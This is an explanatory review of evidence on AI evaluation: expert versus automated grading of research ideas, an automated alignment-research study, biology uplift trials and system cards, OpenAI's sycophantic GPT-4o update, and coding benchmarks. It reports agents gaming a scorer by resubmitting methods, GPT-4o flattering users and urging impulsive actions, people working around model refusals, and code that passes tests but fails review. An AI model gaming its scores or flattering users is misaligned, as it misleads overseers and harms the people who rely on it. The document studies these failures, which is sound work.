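An idea can also seem novel because the reviewer doesn't know where it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Carrying out the idea would not necessarily reveal the copying, since a copied method may work well.

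The largest study of scientists' taste is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). Bao, Wu and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had written about the question in each scientist's own paper, and 6,749 replied. The respondents cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than about whether it was novel, and they were more willing to adopt hypotheses similar to their own.

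Scientists may prefer hypotheses close to their own work partly because they already have evidence for similar ones. But the preference remained after the researchers took into account how novel, feasible and probable each scientist had rated the ideas. Such ratings therefore depend partly on how well an idea fits the rater's own work. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study can't show whether following that preference leads to better science.

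Rating ideas one at a time can also hide a lack of variety. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models summaries of the earlier work behind thousands of published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers provided, which may have encouraged this. A reviewer who saw only one such idea could reasonably rate it highly without knowing that the model proposes similar ideas about half the time.

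### Automated graders of research ideas

In the first Stanford study, the best automated grader matched the experts' sorting of ideas into good and bad only 53.3% of the time. Newer graders do better in some tests. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on pairs of proposals, and 14 graders matched the researchers' overall preferences between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three graders exceeded 60%. In the study by Bao and colleagues, no language model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure.

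Model graders can also agree with each other more than they agree with experts. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) had experts and models compare research questions by how non-obvious they were. Two experts agreed 60% of the time and two models 52%, but an expert and a model agreed as little as 22% of the time. The experts thought many of the models' questions copied the form of a research gap without being original.

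Two other papers are more favourable to automated graders. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time, but the test used only ten pairs of reports. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between two experts, and of 0.51 to 0.59 between each of its three best graders and the two experts' average rating. The paper calls these levels comparable, but a third expert whose ratings correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the other two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

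Developers can raise agreement by training a model on experts' choices. Bao and colleagues did so, and 69% of the time their biology model picked the idea that a scientist had rated more novel. They compare this with 61% agreement between peer reviewers, although those reviewers were judging conference papers. The scientists whose choices trained the model preferred ideas like their own, so the model might agree with them more partly because it imitates that preference better.

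Two papers use experimental results as the standard instead of reviewers' ratings. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that models without special training did no better than guessing when predicting which of two ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds 11,488 such pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. This removes reviewers' taste from the answer key, but leaderboards probably contain few of the ideas that failed completely.

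### Papers judged by people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose raters who knew the research question unusually well. They gave one question from each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a language model that works through long tasks with tools such as a web browser and a code editor. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's write-ups as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

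Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed the engineering without human help, and the graders thought their initial hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small tests and rarely returned to them. One question was how to detect when a particular kind of model is given data that differ from the data it was designed for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem for months, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

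The agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft and mostly gave a "Weak Reject". It flagged many of the faults that the experts later raised, but listed them alongside minor ones. An outside automated tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

The experts were not neutral, because they knew that an AI agent had written the papers, had chosen their own approaches to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The study did not include a paper by a person given the same six days, and we can't tell from two rejections whether the graders would have recognised a good paper by an agent.

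The main criticisms don't depend on taste, though. Anyone can check whether a few failed tests prove that something is impossible, or whether a paper exceeds the conference's page limit, as both papers did. The team found many of the same failures when they repeated one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Measuring the result instead

In some research, a test can show whether an idea worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. Agents proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate program. The score on each benchmark was the share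 of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that work on all of them. On two benchmarks, closing half of each gap scores 0.50, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.30.

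The highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In almost every comparison, the selected methods reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tests models in simulated adversarial situations.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the highest score among roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues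 acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The main benefit of this design is that a persuasive proposal gets no credit unless the method works. It also makes many trials feasible. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all, while the 43 projects at Stanford took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time.

In one test, extra agents could use only ideas that a language model rated as novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy, so the novelty rating poorly predicted which method would work.

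This design still relies on expert judgment to choose the benchmarks and, in some tests, on language models to score the replies. The agents could also exploit the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases.

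A method could also do harm that none of the tests measured. In the main experiments, the agents' methods had to preserve a model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A model that began refusing a parent's question about an accidental overdose might pass all three checks. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues did reject methods that increased such refusals. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also call their benchmarks only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

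In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to raise the Petri audit score of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The score rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the training targeted the Petri audit, the audit was no longer an independent check.

Failures that are new, rare or visible only after days of work may have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important, hard-to-check tasks, where a result could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Without a benchmark score, a developer would have to ask experts to read the work, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and the experts might not have months of experience with the question.

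## Expert-scored biology answers and a laboratory trial

Letting people try to make a biological weapon with a model's help would be unethical, so developers and research institutes ask specialists to probe the model, or have experts score plans that people write with and without it. A few groups have also compared how well people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model. In the largest of these trials, models helped much less than most experts had expected.

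### Two trials of written plans

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet.

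Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and rubrics. One of the firm's experts, with a PhD in virology, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the writer had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores. Unlike HealthBench's rubrics, the scoring gave no credit for later steps in a part of the task if a participant missed an early one, because that mistake would have stopped the work in practice.

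Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than biologists without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the company notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The trial was too small to detect modest effects reliably. With 25 people in each arm, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance after the correction.

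The biologists may have gained more than the students because they knew what to ask, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The completeness scores may partly reflect length, since GPT-4 writes long answers and people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find.

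The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied teams instead of individuals. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams played attackers and wrote plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts then scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to a second-hand account by AI CERTs, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). A team that focused on getting around models' safeguards got the highest score. Skilled users may get more out of a model, but one team's score is too little evidence to conclude this.

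RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But the study measured experts' opinions of plans, and nobody knows how much more likely a plan that scores 6 is to succeed than one that scores 5. The study also had only 15 teams, according to Walsh (2024), so differences in team ability could easily have hidden a real effect. Walsh argues that both trials are more useful for designing better studies than as definitive findings.

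OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not know how large an improvement in its trial's scores would be dangerous. It added that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

### Expert judgement in the 2026 system cards

Developers now combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 assesses one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is public and has safeguards that block dangerous biology requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to selected partners.

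Under Anthropic's two thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare human expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company calls the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models, and says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

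These statements are compatible because the CB-2 threshold is about replacing experts. A model could speed up a team that already has experts, and improve its chances of success, without reaching that threshold. But the verdict depends on the line between helping an expert and replacing one, and that line can't be determined from test scores.

The evidence ranges from measurements to opinions:

| Evidence on Mythos 5 | Result | Basis |
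|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.56, compared with 0.221 for experts | Answer key |
| Predicting the properties of unpublished biological sequences | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | Experimental data |
| Plans to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Ratings by independent experts |
| Time needed to produce those plans without AI | 40 to 95 working days | Estimates by the same experts |
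| Help in planning a catastrophic scenario | Moderate to high at most stages | Participants' own reports |
| CB-2 threshold | Not crossed | Anthropic's judgement |

Evaluators must use judgement even to connect measurements to the threat. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below Anthropic's 0.80 mark for notable performance and an earlier model's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps credited by the rubric, and does not believe the model had become less capable. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the company relied on its own view of the answers instead of the score.

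Anthropic describes the crop exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capabilities. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to write a plan. Anthropic suggests access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it.

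Five other teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic scenario. They reported the least help with acquiring materials and with production, and every plan had critical gaps. Expert testers also found that the model had few original ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic says it decided that the model had not reached CB-2 mainly because of the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. It acknowledges that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work.

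The claim about well-resourced actors is an informed judgement, because no such group took part in a trial and nobody measured how much the model would raise the group's chances of success. OpenAI argues that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient, so developers have to act on judgements like this. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

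The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes another small trial of written plans, which tested whether an early version of the Beam model gave novices more help with planning than the model Kimi K3 did. Outside specialists helped write the scoring criteria and weights. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, citing the small sample and an outlier, but these are reasons to be unsure rather than evidence of no effect. Comparing two models also doesn't show whether either is more useful than the internet, although uniformly poor plans would be some evidence that neither had helped much.

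### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

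Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or human help, and had to work out which materials to use. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus from its genetic code. Staff judged samples against written criteria without knowing which group had produced each one. For example, the cells a participant grew had to survive and multiply, however good the plan for growing them was.

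| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Core sequence, later Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Typical task, later Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) was close to significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who attended fewer can unbalance randomised groups.

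The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a small early lead can carry through to many later steps.

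### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main result depends on very few people. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference, or roughly two and a half times the internet group's success rate.

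Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The interval around the main result runs from about 0.25 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the trial is compatible with models hindering novices, making no difference or more than doubling the number who succeed.

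The Bayesian analysis combines data from all five tasks. It assumes that the effects of models on different tasks are related, so a clear result on one task can inform the estimate for another. It estimates an 85.5% probability that models help on a typical task. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates. The estimate also probably depends heavily on tasks that many people completed, such as cell culture, while an attacker would have to complete the hard ones too.

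The same analysis estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, which includes a DNA-assembly task that slightly fewer people completed with models than without. Multiplying a 1.42-fold gain across three tasks, which gives nearly threefold, would therefore overstate the overall gain.

Whether a gain of this size matters depends on how many people try and what else stands in their way. If 100 novices attempted the core sequence, a 1.42-fold improvement would raise the number who succeed from about seven to about nine. That difference would be trivial for most purposes, but perhaps not for a weapon that could kill thousands. The trial is good evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions.

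### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results were known, how many participants would complete the core sequence. The 77 included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
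| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated novices the most, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is to start. The virologists may have been closer on how much models would help. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, which matches the later Bayesian estimate for the core sequence, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. However, the Bayesian estimate is too uncertain to show which group was right.

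These errors matter because developers rely on similar experts to judge how much a model would help a novice. An expert can recognise a correct answer but still misjudge what a novice would do with it.

Expert forecasts of epidemic risk have also depended on written tests. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

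After Parry and colleagues revealed the trial's results, 65 people again forecast the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. They therefore treated laboratory results as relevant to the danger, but thought even a fivefold gain would only roughly double their original estimate of the risk. No outbreak data exist to check these forecasts.

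### Is hands-on skill what was missing?

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger gains than the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

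The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing something or watching others do it. Some of Hong and colleagues' findings support this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Participants who had models also found them less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

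But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye. More than half of the internet group still managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Participants had more trouble with DNA assembly, where they needed the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and it often got these wrong.

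Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reach a similar conclusion from the participants' conversations with the models. Their reanalysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. The models had done well on expert-written test questions, but a novice may ask vaguer questions and be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. High test scores could therefore overstate how much the models help novices, even when the obstacle is the written advice rather than practical skill.

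In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn against relying on lab inexperience as protection, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The cell culture results partly support this, but more than 90% of the internet group failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even though the trial supplied the laboratory and materials. Jia and colleagues also draw on their own laboratory experience, so their argument is another expert judgement about what novices can do.

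### Newer models and better-trained users

The trial might also understate what models can do for people who mean harm. Participants could work and study only during sessions, while a determined group could take months. Some participants never learned to use the models well, and 40% never uploaded an image. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

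The trial's data neither support nor refute this. Participants who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. The benefit did not clearly depend on experience in biology, but all the participants were close to beginners.

A stronger objection is that the trial used older models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those in the trial, including on the DNA-assembly questions that had caused so much trouble. If wrong advice was a major barrier, newer models could make a larger difference. But the reanalysis assessed only written advice and included no new laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that are closer to laboratory work, in which models interpret raw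 experimental data, but a good interpretation still has to reach someone who can act on it.

Higher scores on the older tests are weaker evidence. In a post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Trial participants could use o3, but the group with models still showed no clear advantage on the core sequence. A newer model's higher score on such questions is therefore not a good reason to expect novices to succeed now.

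After learning the results, the forecasters expected little change. They predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. But their first forecasts had been far off, and they made the new ones before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026.

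The evidence from mid-2025 justifies some scepticism when a developer infers from written scores that a model would help beginners in a laboratory. It is much less useful for assessing Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5, which concerns a newer model and teams that already have money and expertise. According to the METR post, trials with such teams would be much harder to run, because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

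## Cases in which experts saw what tests and user data missed

Virologists overestimated how many novices would finish the laboratory trial, but experts are sometimes right when other measures are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in automated evaluations and a user trial, although some of the company's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

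### Four checks on one update

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

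Before the release, OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies, how often people used it | Users liked it |
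| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that in one such test, users preferred the new ChatGPT version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

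The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Unlike the psychiatrists and physicians in earlier cases, they relied partly on taste, and OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks".

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, which would mean the testers noticed a change without identifying the danger. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that the team did find the model too sycophantic, in which case managers overruled a precise warning.

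OpenAI says it had to weigh subjective impressions against good evaluations and positive signals from users, and that it made the wrong call. The Decoder attributes the decision to managers who put engagement first.

The user data were weaker evidence than they looked because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added a training reward based on such clicks. A model trained to please users will probably do well on a test of whether it pleases them, much as the medical models did well with the graders that trained them. OpenAI suspects that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. None of the offline evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

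The episode doesn't show that vibe checks are reliable in general. OpenAI says its experts try each new model before launch, so they had presumably also tried the version that the company restored. According to The Decoder, that version had sycophancy problems of its own. The same investigation, published in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

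To judge the testers properly, we would also need to know how often they were uneasy about updates that turned out fine. But even if most of their warnings were false alarms, spending a week testing for flattery would have done much less harm than releasing a flawed model to a service with 500 million weekly users.

### Did the change last?

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

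Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. It also cites outside research by a team from City University of New York and King's College London, which found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and by Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

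Some of the problem may remain in a subtler form. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed "with part of that". When she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered, "Broadly, yes." But a few informal tests by one person are weak evidence, and the two claims may not be equally well supported.

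None of this shows whether OpenAI has kept its most important promise, to let a tester's unease stop a release that users liked, because the tests measure only how the models behave, and OpenAI could have improved that through training alone.

GPT-4o stayed in use much longer than OpenAI had intended. The company tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. It later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, and said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

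The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a report that OpenAI officials had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The lawsuits don't establish that the chatbot caused these events, and one user credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. But users' protests against the model's removal show that a model's popularity is a poor guide to its safety.

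### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to need less expert judgement because a program can test whether code works. Developers propose a change to a shared project in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Many coding benchmarks replace the maintainers' decision with automated tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests the projects' developers had written. METR then reviewed one solution for each of 15 tasks. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

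All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, two had other quality problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. One task asked for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version worked, but it rebuilt a tool the project already had and repeated some unnecessary checks.

Most of these faults would be quick to fix. METR estimated that the four passing solutions needed an average of 26 minutes of work each, whereas the tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates by METR, not the maintainers, and four solutions is a very small sample.

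METR (2026) therefore ran a larger study with four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 solutions from five models to 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each solution, although some may have guessed.

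The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so their decisions could differ considerably from the original ones. Their disagreements with those decisions were mostly about finishing touches, since on average they rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable. No maintainer is reported to have judged the same solution twice, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from inconsistent judgments and how much from standards changing over the years.

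METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This narrows the average gap between the models' pass rate on the tests and their acceptance rate from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' solutions passed the tests and about 23% satisfied the maintainers, who therefore accepted about 40% of the solutions that passed. Dividing by 0.68 raises this to a little under 60%, so the maintainers would reject a little over 40%, which METR describes as roughly half.

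The adjusted share of rejected solutions is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 solutions. A rough 95% interval for the 68% is 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted share between 28% and 51%. The comparison with human work is also uneven. Human developers had usually improved their solutions after feedback, while the models had one attempt, and a maintainer might have recognised code that was already in the project. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

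The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a solution:

- It was badly written or didn't follow the project's standards.
- It broke other code.
- It didn't solve the problem.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions had faults in their core function. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

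Counting these rejections also lowers estimates of how capable the models are. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the tests substantially overstate the horizon, but the exact figures are unstable because the problems vary little in length. The study included no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and METR expects that better instructions or a chance to respond to feedback would resolve many of the faults.

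### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced software engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

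OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults in the tests or the description | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't include that name, so a developer could fix the fault correctly and still fail. In another, the tests checked three faults that the original programmer had fixed at once, but the description covered only one of them.

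The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and OpenAI didn't check the others. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. Because of this selection, the audit was good at finding tests that were too strict, but not tests that let faulty code pass, which was the problem METR's maintainers found.

The audit weakens METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. METR's own check found only one valid solution among 27 problems, but METR hadn't chosen the problems at random. If the tests wrongly failed more solutions than that, the gap of 24.2 points is too large. The share of passing solutions that the maintainers rejected would not change.

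Experts had already screened this benchmark in 2024, with three reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests. At least 82 of the 500 problems they kept still had serious flaws. The later reviewers had an easier job in one respect, because they knew where to look from a capable model's repeated failures.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, after which the company withdrew its recommendation of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents' review in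 4.1%. OpenAI doesn't establish which review was right in each case, but anyone could check by writing an incomplete solution and running the tests.

### Developers who thought they were faster

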